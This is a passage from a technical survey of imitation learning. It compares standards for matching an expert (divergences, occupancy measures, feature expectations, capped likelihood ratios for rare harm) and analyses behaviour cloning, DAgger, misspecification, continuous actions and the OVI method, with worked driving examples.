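If returns lie between 0 and 10 and the total variation distance (TV) between the learner and the expert is 0.01, the learner's expected return is at most 0.1 below the expert's. Foster and colleagues prove a sharper bound for experts who never randomise, 4R × Hel², where R is the maximum return and Hel² is the squared Hellinger distance. When Hel² is 0.0001, TV could be as large as 0.01, so the TV bound is 0.01R, while theirs is 0.0004R. For experts who do randomise, they add a term of √(6σ² × Hel²), where σ² measures how much the expert's own choices differ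 in quality. This term is zero if the expert only randomises between equally good actions.

Equal returns do not imply small divergences. The two routes have equal returns if the reward ignores the school, but TV is 1, Hel² is 2 and KL is infinite, the largest value that each can take.

### Occupancy measures

For most rewards, the order of events in a run does not matter, only how often each state and action comes up. The occupancy measure records this. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

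ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

the expected discounted number of times that the policy π is in state s and takes action a. An additive reward pays R(s, a) on each such occasion, so the value of the policy is Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value for every additive reward, including rewards that nobody has thought of. On the right-hand road, the learner visits states that the expert never visits, so the occupancy measures differ, and one of the rewards that separates them is the penalty for passing the school.

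The link also holds approximately. If the horizon is fixed at H steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest value gap that any reward can produce is the sum, over the H steps, of the total variation between the learner's and the expert's occupancies at that step. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* uses this link to explain why so many methods try to match occupancy. If the learner has to do about as well as the expert whatever the reward is, matching occupancy is essentially the whole task. If the learner's distribution over runs is close to the expert's, their occupancies are at least as close, because the state and action at each step are part of the run.

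Does equal occupancy imply equal runs? It does if both policies are stationary, choosing actions from the current state alone. Ho and Ermon cite a result that only one stationary policy has a given occupancy measure, and dividing recovers it: π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions. (In states that the policy never visits, the formula leaves the action open.)

A learner can match the occupancies of an expert with a memory and still produce different runs. Suppose a delivery driver has two legs to cover each day, each by a fast road (reward 1) or a slow one (reward 0), and the state does not record which road the driver took first. The expert tosses a coin in the morning and takes fast roads all day or slow roads all day. The learner tosses a new coin for each leg. Both take the fast road on half of all first legs and half of all second legs, so they have the same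 occupancies and the same average return of 1. But on half of all days the learner takes one fast road and one slow road, for a return of 1, while the expert never mixes the roads and always gets a return of 0 or 2. The total variation between their runs is therefore ½.

The difference matters when the expert cares about risk, as people who drive or invest usually do. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* proposes comparing the whole distribution of returns instead of its average. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, times how far it moves. Turning the expert's returns into the learner's means moving a quarter of the probability from 0 to 1 and a quarter from 2 to 1, so the distance is ½. If the distance is ε, the learner's average return is within ε of the expert's, and its average over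 the worst 10% of runs is within 10ε. The paper proves that in one three-step problem, every memoryless policy is at least 0.5 away from a certain expert in this distance. The policies it learns also depend on roughly how much reward has been collected so far. Total variation would be too strict a measure, because in some problems the number of demonstrations needed would grow exponentially with the horizon.

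### Feature expectations

Matching the occupancy of every state and action asks for a lot, and most of the detail may be irrelevant. Abbeel and Ng compare only a list of measured features. If φ(s) is the list of measurements in state s, the feature expectations of a policy are

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)],

the expected discounted total of each measurement. Without discounting, both drivers in the two-routes example have the totals (1 toll, 3 steps). Equal occupancy always gives equal feature expectations, since the totals depend only on how often each state comes up. With a separate feature for every pair of state and action, the two standards would be the same.

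Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The value of a policy is then w·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ × ε ≤ ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The length ‖w‖₂ is never more than ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which Abbeel and Ng assume is at most 1. The toll and step weights add up to 3 in absolute value, so in that example the values are within 3ε of each other. The argument holds for every w at once, so the learner can match the expert's value without finding out what w is.

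Equal feature expectations do not imply equal occupancy, as the two routes show. Equal returns also do not imply equal feature expectations. A route of 5 steps without a toll also scores −5, but it would be the better route if a toll cost 3 instead of 2. A learner may also match the expert only on average, because Abbeel and Ng let it pick one of several policies at random before each run. If the expert has exactly one close pass on every trip, the learner could match this by having none on half its trips and two on the rest, and never drive like the expert.

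The guarantee covers only rewards that the features can express. If the true reward contains a leftover of up to e per state, Abbeel and Ng show that the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to e. This bound is reassuring if e is small, but the school's leftover is 4, nearly as large as the score for the whole trip. Listing schools as a feature solves the problem because the expert's totals become (1, 3, 0) and the learner's (1, 3, 1), so they no longer match. Whether a learner is "like the expert" therefore depends on which features the designer listed.

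Ho and Ermon warn that a narrow list often fails to produce expert-like policies, but also that matching the expert's occupancy everywhere is impractical. A finite set of demonstrations leaves out most states of a large environment, so a learner that matched the recorded counts exactly would have to avoid every state the expert did not happen to visit during recording.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe this choice in general terms. The designer picks a class F of functions that might be the reward, and the learner minimises

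the largest value, over f in F, of E_E[Σ f(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_π[Σ f(sₜ, aₜ)].

If F contains every bounded function of state and action, this is occupancy matching. If F contains only weighted sums of the features, it is feature matching, and if F contains only the true reward, it is the value gap itself. As long as the true reward is in F, the learner falls short of the expert by at most this quantity. A larger F is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also gives the learner more to match.

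### Doing no worse than the expert

Matching an expert's totals also means matching the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, complain that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee makes the learner do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". They adopt a one-sided standard instead. They define the features so that more is always better (money saved at tolls, say, rather than tolls paid), and look for the policy that maximises

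the smallest value, over weights w ≥ 0 adding up to 1, of w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E).

If this value is zero or more, the learner does at least as well as the expert for every such reward. Because all the weight could fall on a single feature, the learner has to do at least as well as the expert on each one. Syed and Schapire prove that such a policy always exists.

Suppose a third route to the town takes 2 steps and passes one toll. It beats the expert's route whatever the weights are, and it scores −4 under the true weights. Feature matching counts the missing step as an error, but the one-sided standard accepts the route. A fourth route, with 4 steps and no toll, also scores −4. The one-sided standard is too cautious here and rejects it, because the route would be worse than the expert's if only steps mattered, and the learner doesn't know that tolls matter too.

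The drawback of the one-sided standard is that someone has to decide correctly whether each feature is good or bad. If the expert takes a longer route for the view, a learner that counts extra steps as bad will treat a shorter route without the view as an improvement. Syed and Schapire acknowledge that a learner that beats the expert is to some extent ignoring the expert and relying on the designer's assumptions. Unlisted features also become more dangerous under this standard. If the 2-step route passes the school, the learner has a positive reason to take it, and scores −8.

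Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, adopt the weakest standard, that the learner's return under the true reward should be at most ε below the expert's. An identity called the performance difference lemma shows which disagreements matter to it. Write Q_E(s, a) for the expected return from state s onwards if the learner takes action a there and the expert takes over afterwards. The value gap is then the sum, over the steps of the learner's own runs, of

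Σₐ (π_E(a|s) − π(a|s)) × Q_E(s, a).

At the junction, Q_E is −5 for both left and right, so total disagreement with the expert there doesn't lower the return. With the school, Q_E is −5 for left and −9 for right, a gap of 4. How an expert chooses between equally good actions doesn't affect the return, so a learner that copies these choices wastes effort.

Viano and colleagues tested this in an artificial environment where an expert could choose among an enormous number of equally good policies. Their learner, OVI, closed the gap in return much faster than DAgger, which tries to copy the expert's actions. During training, the total variation between DAgger's runs and the expert's fell, while OVI's stayed the same, so OVI learned to do as well as the expert without coming to resemble it. The researchers designed this environment to bring out the difference, but OVI also did well on four standard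 control tasks. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on these tasks too when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's (64 units per layer). They got worse as the network shrank, whereas OVI still did well with only 2 units per layer.

### Sharing the expert's reward

The learner could also aim to recover the expert's reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a reward by a list of numbers θ and measure the error in an estimate θ̂ as (θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂), where the matrix A determines how much an error in each direction counts.

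An expert and a learner with the same reward may still act differently. At the junction, both routes are optimal at −5 each, so the two may take different roads. If the expert makes mistakes, a learner that has the same reward and plans better will act differently and earn more. Getting from reward to behaviour requires a rule that both follow. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's rule gives a bonus for randomness, which makes the best policy unique. This policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β sets the size of the bonus and Q is the best achievable total of reward and bonus after that action. At the junction, where the roads are equally good, it goes left half of the time. An expert who always goes left does not fit the rule with that reward, so the learner would have to conclude that the expert's reward is lower on the right-hand road.

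When expert and learner both follow such a rule, the same reward gives the same runs. But several rewards can produce the same behaviour, which is the central difficulty of IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour choose A so that reward errors with no effect on behaviour are not counted. With that choice and enough demonstrations, the error in the reward and the divergence between runs are equal up to constant factors.

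Learning the reward itself is useful because, as with the cautious and brisk drives, the reward can still apply on a new road where the copied behaviour would be the wrong choice.

### Rare harm

A learner can have nearly the same average return as the expert, or nearly the same distribution over runs, and still cause rare disasters far more often. Suppose the expert causes some harm in 1 run out of 10,000. A learner whose distribution over runs is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the expert's can give any event up to 0.01 more probability, so it may cause the harm in 0.0001 + 0.01 = 1.01% of its runs, which is 101 times the expert's rate.

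The bound of R × TV on the value gap still holds, but R now has to include the harm. If ordinary returns lie between 0 and 10, the harm reduces the return by 100,000, and TV is 0.01, the bound is about 1,000, a hundred times the best ordinary return.

A cap on the likelihood ratio gives better protection. If P_π(τ) ≤ 2 × P_E(τ) for every run τ, the learner is at most twice as likely as the expert to do anything, and it never does anything the expert never does. The harm therefore happens in at most 2 runs out of 10,000. The expected cost of the harm is at most 20 per run, compared with 10 for the expert and 1,010 for the learner within a total variation of 0.01 of the expert.

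A quantilizer is one kind of agent with such a cap. It ranks the expert's possible actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q of them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the expert, so q = ½ gives a cap of 2. The essay *when to use quantilization* treats imitation as the case q = 1. According to the essay, the argument for quantilizing is most compelling where actions can turn out much worse than expected but not much better.

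The cap has to apply to whole runs. If the learner may double the probability of each action, the ratio for a run can double at every step and reach 16,384 after 14 steps. A ratio that large no longer rules out harm in every run. The cap also does little to ensure competence. If the expert fails at 5% of tasks, a capped learner could fail at 10%, and the total variation between their runs can be as high as ½. A designer who wants a competent and safe learner may need both limits.

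KL divergence lies in between, and the bound it gives depends on its direction. With the same expert, a KL(P_π‖P_E) of 0.01 allows the harm in at most about 0.4% of the learner's runs. The same value of the reverse, KL(P_E‖P_π), which the logarithmic loss controls, allows about 1.05%. Cohen and Hutter's imitator, which asks for help, has a guarantee in the safer direction, KL(P_π‖P_E). They argue that ordinary bounds on average loss miss something about rare events. People accept risks of one in ten, but if experts keep a harm to one in a billion, they probably have strong reasons to avoid it. A rise from one in a billion to 1% should therefore worry people much more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

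### What each standard asks the learner to know

Meeting a stronger standard doesn't always require more knowledge. Matching whole runs is among the most demanding standards, but a learner can pursue it from recorded states and actions alone because the dynamics cancel. Matching feature expectations is easier, but the learner must know its own feature expectations, which requires the dynamics, a simulator or practice. The table also shows what follows from meeting each standard.

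| Standard | Condition | What follows | What the learner has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same actions in the expert's states | Small L | At most H × L of runs contain a disagreement | The expert's states and actions |
| Same runs | Small TV, Hel² or KL | Similar occupancy, feature expectations and returns | The expert's states and actions, and a set of policies that includes the expert's |
| Same occupancy | ρ_π ≈ ρ_E | Similar feature expectations, and similar value for every additive reward | Also how often its own policy reaches each state |
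| Same feature expectations | μ(π) ≈ μ(π_E) | Similar value for every reward w·φ | The features, and their totals for the expert and itself |
| No worse on any feature | μ(π) ≥ μ(π_E) for each feature | At least the expert's value whenever w ≥ 0 | Also whether each feature is good or bad |
| Return only | Return at most ε below the expert's | Nothing about any other reward | For OVI, a set of value functions that includes the expert's, and the expert's answers |
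| Same reward | θ̂ ≈ θ | Similar runs, if both follow one rule from reward to behaviour | A set of possible rewards, that rule, and the dynamics or a way to practise |
| Capped ratio | P_π(τ) ≤ c × P_E(τ) | Any harm is at most c times as likely as under the expert | How likely the expert is to do even very rare things |

Swamy and colleagues sort methods by whether they require access to the environment and an expert who answers questions. Comparing the learner's total reward with the expert's over whole runs requires the environment but no questions. A learner with neither can still compare its actions with the expert's in the recorded states, weighting each difference by how much it might affect the rest of the run. Making that comparison in the states the learner itself reaches requires both.

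OVI belongs to the group that needs both, and Viano and colleagues prove that the questions are necessary. With only recorded demonstrations, the number a learner needs grows with the number of states in the worst case, even if it has just two candidate value functions and one of them is the expert's. When the dynamics are unknown, knowing the reward exactly is not enough either, because the learner still doesn't know which actions lead to good states. A learner that knows the dynamics can plan as soon as it has the reward.

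Applying the capped ratio requires knowing how often the expert causes harm, which demonstrations rarely show. If an expert causes harm once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 recorded runs include no harm. Those recordings would look the same if the expert's true rate were one in a billion or zero, but a cap of 2 would allow a different rate of harm in each case.

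## Copying the expert's actions

Behaviour cloning trains a model on demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state, much as a program learns to label photographs. Pomerleau applied it to driving in 1988. Engineers now use it to train robots and, under the name supervised fine-tuning, language models.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record n runs of the expert and split them into pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. A thousand drives of 100 steps give 100,000 pairs.
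2. Choose a class of policies Π, such as everything a neural network of a certain size can produce.
3. Find the policy in Π with the smallest logarithmic loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over all the pairs. A policy that gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1 for that pair, and one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6.
4. Run the policy from a new starting state and let it choose every action itself.

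The first three steps don't use the dynamics, so a learner with a perfect simulator learns the same policy as a learner without one. Cloning is therefore easy to apply when no simulator is available, but in an MDP\R it ignores most of what the learner knows. The dynamics matter only in the fourth step, when each action the learner picks affects which state it faces next.

### How small errors add up

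Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and that after its first mistake it never finds its way back. The expert earns 1 at every step. The learner earns 1 at step t only if it has made no mistake so far, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. Over H steps, its expected loss compared with the expert is

H − Σₜ (1 − ε)ᵗ, with t running from 1 to H.

Because (1 − ε)ᵗ is at least 1 − tε, the loss is at most ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2, a bound that grows roughly with the square of the horizon. When H is 100, the learner loses about 37 steps if ε is 0.01 and about 5 if ε is 0.001. Doubling the drive to 200 steps at ε = 0.001 raises the loss to about 19, nearly four times as much.

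A program that labels 100 unrelated photographs with the same 1% error rate gets one wrong on average, but the driver loses 37 steps because a wrong action changes the states that follow. The demonstrations cover only the middle of the lane, so a learner that drifts towards the kerb has no examples to follow, and its next action is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding error. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the quadratic growth can happen even in a process with only three states.

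### Labels for the learner's own states

A learner that copies an expert driver might never recover from a mistake, for one of two reasons. Recovery may be impossible even for the expert, as when the car has gone over a cliff. Or the recordings may not show how to recover. If the car is half a metre too far to the right, the expert would steer back within a second, but never had to while being recorded. More examples can fix only the second problem, and they have to come from the states the learner reaches.

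DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects those examples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as cloning in a loop. The learner first clones the demonstrations and then drives with the resulting policy. For each state the learner reached, the expert gives the action it should have taken. The learner adds these answers to its original data, retrains on everything, and drives again. After several rounds, the data covers the states that the learner's mistakes lead to.

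Whether DAgger helps depends on the recoverability parameter μ, the most that a single wrong action can lower the return if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A learner that errs with probability ε per step on its own runs, and otherwise acts like the expert, loses at most about μHε. If steering back takes one step, a learner with a 1% error rate loses one step out of 100 instead of 37. If one wrong action can send the car over a cliff, μ can be as large as H, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

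According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), human experts struggle to give good corrections in DAgger because constant switching between their actions and the learner's makes the system oscillate. The variant HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over and hand back control once the situation is safe. DART doesn't need to query the expert. It adds noise during the demonstrations, so the recordings include the expert's corrections of small deviations.

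Asking the expert questions takes much less effort when the expert is a program. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same loop to language models that carry out tasks. A student model works on the task, and a teacher model supplies the action it would have taken in each state the student reached. In on-policy distillation, a closely related method, the student writes replies and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the student's own words. A learner in a simulator can also make mistakes without hurting anyone.

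### Why the square of the horizon can disappear

For more than a decade, the textbook view was that the loss from cloning grows with H² and that DAgger can reduce this growth to H. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of this gap came from how people had analysed cloning.

The calculation with ε is correct but takes ε as given, and ε depends on the demonstrations. Suppose that Π contains a million deterministic policies, including the expert's. A policy that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction p of runs has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of agreeing with all n demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrations, the chance that at least one policy with p above 1.85% agrees with them all is less than 1%. A learner that picks any policy consistent with the data will therefore almost certainly match the expert from start to finish in at least 98.15% of runs, however long the runs are.

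If each step gives a reward of up to 1, the learner's average loss is at most 1.85 over 100 steps and 18.5 over 1,000, so the bound grows linearly with the number of steps. If the learner is rewarded only for arriving, and the total reward for a run is at most 1, the average loss is at most 0.0185 however long the run is.

The older analysis bounded the share of steps on which the learner disagrees with the expert, then multiplied by H to allow for every disagreement falling in a different run. But disagreements spread over many runs are easy to detect. A policy that disagrees on 1% of steps (ε = 0.01) departs from the expert in 63% of 100-step runs, so twenty demonstrations would almost certainly rule out this policy and every one like it.

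This elimination argument requires a learner that fits every demonstration exactly. The logarithmic loss makes the result sturdier. If every return lies between 0 and R, Foster and colleagues prove that the learner with the smallest logarithmic loss falls short of a deterministic expert by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Stopping the optimisation slightly early adds a loss proportional to R. With a simple count of mistakes, stopping early can add a loss proportional to R × H.

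The result has three conditions. The class has to be realizable, meaning that it contains the expert's policy. The policy also has to share its parameters across steps, as almost every neural network does. If each step has a separate policy, log|Π| grows with H, and the quadratic growth returns when every step carries a reward. In that case, DAgger and a learner that knows the dynamics both still have a provable advantage. Finally, the expert must not randomise. Copying a randomising expert can take on the order of H² demonstrations when every step carries a reward, and querying the expert does not improve this worst case.

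Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions on the policy class, no imitation algorithm can do better than linear growth when every step carries a reward. This holds even if the learner can query the expert and μ is only 1.

The researchers tested the prediction on Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure must control its joints to walk right, and on the Atari game Beamrider. In both, the expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner was a network of the same design that started with random weights. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed the same. As the horizon grew, the learner's shortfall hardly changed on Walker2d and shrank slightly on Beamrider. They suggest this is because longer runs contain more examples.

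In two other tests, the shortfall grew with the horizon. In one, a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. In the other, a car had to avoid obstacles on a grid, and the shortfall grew only slightly. The researchers attribute the growth to the tasks, since the expert network needed larger weights to handle longer runs, especially for the brackets. This is consistent with the theory, where a richer class Π needs more data, but performance still falls as the strings of brackets get longer.

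### Experts that the learner cannot represent

In all of these tests, the learner's network could in principle reproduce the expert exactly. This is rarely true when a robot learns from a person or a small language model learns from a large one. Researchers call the problem misspecified when no policy the learner can represent matches the expert, and much of the debate since 2024 has been about this case.

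The elimination argument fails here because enough data rules out every policy. The learner must then choose the least bad one, and minimizing the logarithmic loss can select a bad one. Suppose again that the expert pulls over for an ambulance in one run out of 1,000, and that the class has only two policies. One copies the expert perfectly except that it never pulls over, and the other picks every action at random. After a single demonstration with an ambulance, the first policy has infinite loss, so minimizing the loss selects the random one.

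Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that even if every policy in the class gives every action a reasonable probability, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's can be about H times as large as for the best policy in the class, where H is the number of steps in a run. If the best policy has a distance of 0.001, the learner's can be on the order of 0.5 over a run of 500 steps. Smoothing the loss and choosing between candidates on fresh data prevent infinite losses but do not remove the factor of H.

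Every method that adds up a separate loss for each step provably has this problem, even if it queries the expert. A method that compares whole runs avoids the problem but is impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, even for a simple family of language models. So if the aim is to reproduce the expert's runs, querying the expert does not remove the effect of the horizon.

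Experimental results are consistent with this. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, trained learners to control a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The expert could see the complete state of the body, while the learner saw only the last three observations, so it could not always tell what the expert would do. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and rescaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. As the horizon grew, the shortfall rose strongly for cloning and less for DAgger. In a separate comparison of final performance, DAgger did best on all three bodies, while cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid.

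Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of data. The comparison with Foster and colleagues is imperfect because the tasks differ and Song's team trained on squared error instead of the logarithmic loss. But Foster and colleagues found that the two losses perform about equally well on Walker2d, so the loss probably does not explain the difference in results.

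Language models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can make the expert from the learner. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) improved a small model by reinforcement learning on number puzzles or school mathematics, then trained the original model to copy the improved one. Cloning the expert's answers matched the expert's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations came from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves more than 95% of the school problems, the cloned model was much less accurate than its expert.

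Their explanation is that the student may be too small to learn the teacher's usual method. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem with algebra in 999 answers out of 1,000 and by trying numbers in the remaining one, and the student is too small to learn the algebra. A thousand demonstrations will contain about one answer that the student could usefully copy. If the student instead writes its own answers and sees the probability the teacher assigns to each, it can learn that trying numbers is better than writing nonsense. This advantage appears even when a whole answer counts as a single action (H = 1), so it does not depend on compounding errors. It does require the teacher's probabilities to agree with the true reward, at least among answers the student can give.

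*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that misspecification can't fully explain cloning's shortcomings, because other teams have found that on-policy distillation beats cloning even when teacher and student have the same architecture. The paper attributes the gap to noise in the teacher's actions. Suppose that at each step, with probability η, the teacher's action comes from a noise source instead of the policy the learner wants to match. A run of H steps is then free of noise with probability (1 − η)ᴴ. At η = 0.1 and H = 100, that is about one run in 38,000, and the number of demonstrations needed to match the noise-free teacher grows at a similar exponential rate. If the learner instead queries the same noisy teacher in states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with H.

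In their experiments with modular arithmetic and school mathematics, a version of on-policy distillation based on this theory clearly beat cloning when the researchers made the teacher noisy, and performed about as well when the teacher was clean. The two teams agree that cloning is fine if the expert is clean and the learner can represent it, but they disagree about how often both conditions hold in practice. Zhang's team found no advantage for distillation between models of the same design, while Sriraman's team assumes that such an advantage exists and tries to explain it.

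### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Foster's guarantee relies on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action in most states. This makes sense for a choice between left and right, but when the expert turns the wheel by 10 degrees, a learner that turns it by 10.001 counts as disagreeing. A very good clone of a smooth driver can therefore disagree at every step, and the total variation distance between its runs and the expert's is then 1. The theory would instead have to measure how far apart the actions are, and small differences can grow. A deviation of one millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

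Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such growth can occur even when the system is stable and the expert acts smoothly without randomising. In a stable system, the effect of a push dies away quickly if nobody interferes. For some of these problems, every smooth and deterministic learner has a larger error in use than on the expert's states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The result applies to any method that learns only from the demonstrations, so switching from cloning to IRL does not help unless the learner can also practise.

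The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a learner that imitates the expert makes one of them unstable, and small errors then grow exponentially. In a simulation of one such system, random controls or none at all eventually gave smaller errors than any of the policies learned from the expert.

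This proof depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner that knows them can avoid the problem, though it may need an enormous amount of computation. In an MDP\R, the learner can tell which of the two worlds it is in. But cloning doesn't use that knowledge, so a robot trained by cloning can fail in this way even if its designer has a perfect simulator.

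Robotics teams often use policies that fall outside the theorem. Some choose several actions at a time before observing the state again (action chunking), and others use diffusion models, which can randomise in complicated ways. Both reduced the errors in the simulation. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also solve the problem for plain cloning, as long as the expert keeps the system stable. If the system can be unstable without the expert's control, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns from recordings alone.

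Later work questions how much of the benefit of chunking comes from limiting compounding errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that committing to k actions at once lowers a bound on error growth from 2ᴴ to about (k + 1)^(H/k), but a policy that observes the state at every step and acts on an older one achieves the same reduction. In the robot experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors strongly affected the best number of actions to commit to only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations. With larger datasets, it mattered more whether the expert acted on the current state alone or also on what had happened before. Errors can therefore grow exponentially in control problems, but a robot that fails after cloning may be failing for another reason.

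### Learning what the expert's actions are worth

If the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, it may help to represent something simpler. Foster and colleagues had already described a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a rule too intricate to learn from a few runs, but the second action can correct any mistake in the first. A learner restricted to recordings has to learn the intricate rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction from only a handful of runs.

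Viano and colleagues' method, OVI, goes further by trying to represent only the value function Q_E, which gives the expected return after each action if the expert then takes over. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally good lanes according to the song on the radio. A policy that copies this driver has to recognise songs, but the value function only has to give both lanes the same value. Viano and colleagues construct a family of problems with many irrelevant details like this. In these problems, any class containing all the experts' policies must be exponentially large, but a two-dimensional class of value functions is enough.

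The learner observes no rewards, so it cannot measure Q_E directly. OVI uses the expert's answers instead, and works through a run one step at a time:

1. Drive with the policy learned so far to collect states at step h, and ask the expert for an action in each.
2. Among the candidate value functions, find the one that makes the expert's actions look best compared with the learner's.
3. Raise the probability of the actions that this function rates highly, multiplying each by exp(ηQ), where η is a small learning rate.
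4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, average the resulting policies, and move on to step h + 1.

By the end, no candidate value function can make the expert look much better than the learner. Since the true Q_E is one of the candidates, the learner's return must be close to the expert's. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and with H⁵/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable shortfall. It does not depend on the size of the policy class. With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and returns of at most 1, the bound is above 10¹⁴ questions, so it shows that the approach is sound but is useless for estimating how many questions the learner would need.

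In the experiments, the learners needed far fewer questions. The tasks were the four control tasks mentioned earlier, which include balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units. Methods that learn from recordings got 10 expert runs, while methods that question the expert got 10 rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's own runs. Each experiment used 50 random seeds.

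OVI held up better than cloning and DAgger as the networks shrank, and it had the highest returns across the range of sizes. SPOIL, a method that learns values from recordings alone, generally deteriorated faster than OVI, especially on the pole and the pendulum. The advantage therefore seems to require both learning a value function and questioning the expert. However, the tasks were small, and network width is only a stand-in for what a learner can represent. The experiments also used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, which the theorem does not cover. Nobody has yet shown the same gain with large language models, where small students and large teachers are common.

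A learner that has candidate value functions but cannot question the expert can fail. If it knows that two lanes are equally good, it may take the one the expert never uses and end up on a road that no recording covers. Viano and colleagues build an example with three states and two steps in which every learner that derives its actions from the candidate value functions in the usual ways loses at least a quarter of a point on average in one of two possible worlds, even with unlimited recordings. Asking the expert once in the state missing from the recordings would tell the learner which world it is in. The proof, like the one for continuous actions, assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics.

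### Whether to pay for queries

Plain cloning is the sensible place to start, if only because DAgger begins with a clone. It is probably enough when the actions are discrete, the learner sees what the expert saw, and its model is large enough to behave as the expert does. The clearest case is training a language model to copy an improved version of itself. In these cases, money for expert time is usually better spent on more recordings than on a system for having the expert answer the learner's questions.

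Asking the expert questions is worthwhile when the learner is much smaller than the expert, sees less, or learns from a noisy expert, provided that the learner can recover from its mistakes. If the expert is a teacher model or a slow planning program, asking takes little effort, so there is little reason to limit the questions. If the expert is a person, HG-DAgger concentrates their effort on moments when something is going wrong. If nobody can answer questions, the designer can ask for recordings that include recoveries. For example, a driver can start some demonstrations half a metre from the centre of the lane or facing slightly the wrong way, which is easy to set up in a simulator.

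If a single mistake can be fatal, the expert's advice on what to do afterwards doesn't help. It is better to prevent the mistake, either by collecting more demonstrations around the dangerous states or by having the learner stop before it enters them.

A clone that fails in use often still predicts the expert's actions accurately on recordings it has not seen, because those recordings contain only the expert's states. This is one reason a low validation loss is a poor guide to performance. The clone typically does well at first, drifts away from the expert's states, and then does something the expert never would. A designer can check for this without a reward by measuring how far the clone's runs stray from the recorded states and whether they return.

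With a simulator, the designer can also start the clone in a state from late in an expert's run. If the clone drives well from there but goes wrong when it starts from the beginning, it has learned the right actions but drifts away from the states where they apply, so corrections on its own runs should help. If it goes wrong at once, it has not learned what the expert does there, and more demonstrations of that stretch may fix this. If they make no difference but a larger network does, the original network was too small to copy the expert.

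## Using the dynamics to match the expert's results

Behaviour cloning does not use the dynamics. A learner that knows them can simulate its own driving, add up what its policy leads to, such as collisions and time in each lane, and change the policy until the totals match the expert's. Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into an algorithm for a fixed list of features. It works because policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under every reward that is a weighted sum of those features.

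### Guess the weights, plan, compare

The algorithm needs an MDP\R, k features that each lie between 0 and 1, and recorded runs of the expert. It then works as follows:

1. Average the expert's discounted feature totals over the recorded runs. This gives an estimate of μ_E, the expert's feature expectations.
2. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
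4. Treat w·φ(s) as the reward and solve the resulting MDP for its best policy.
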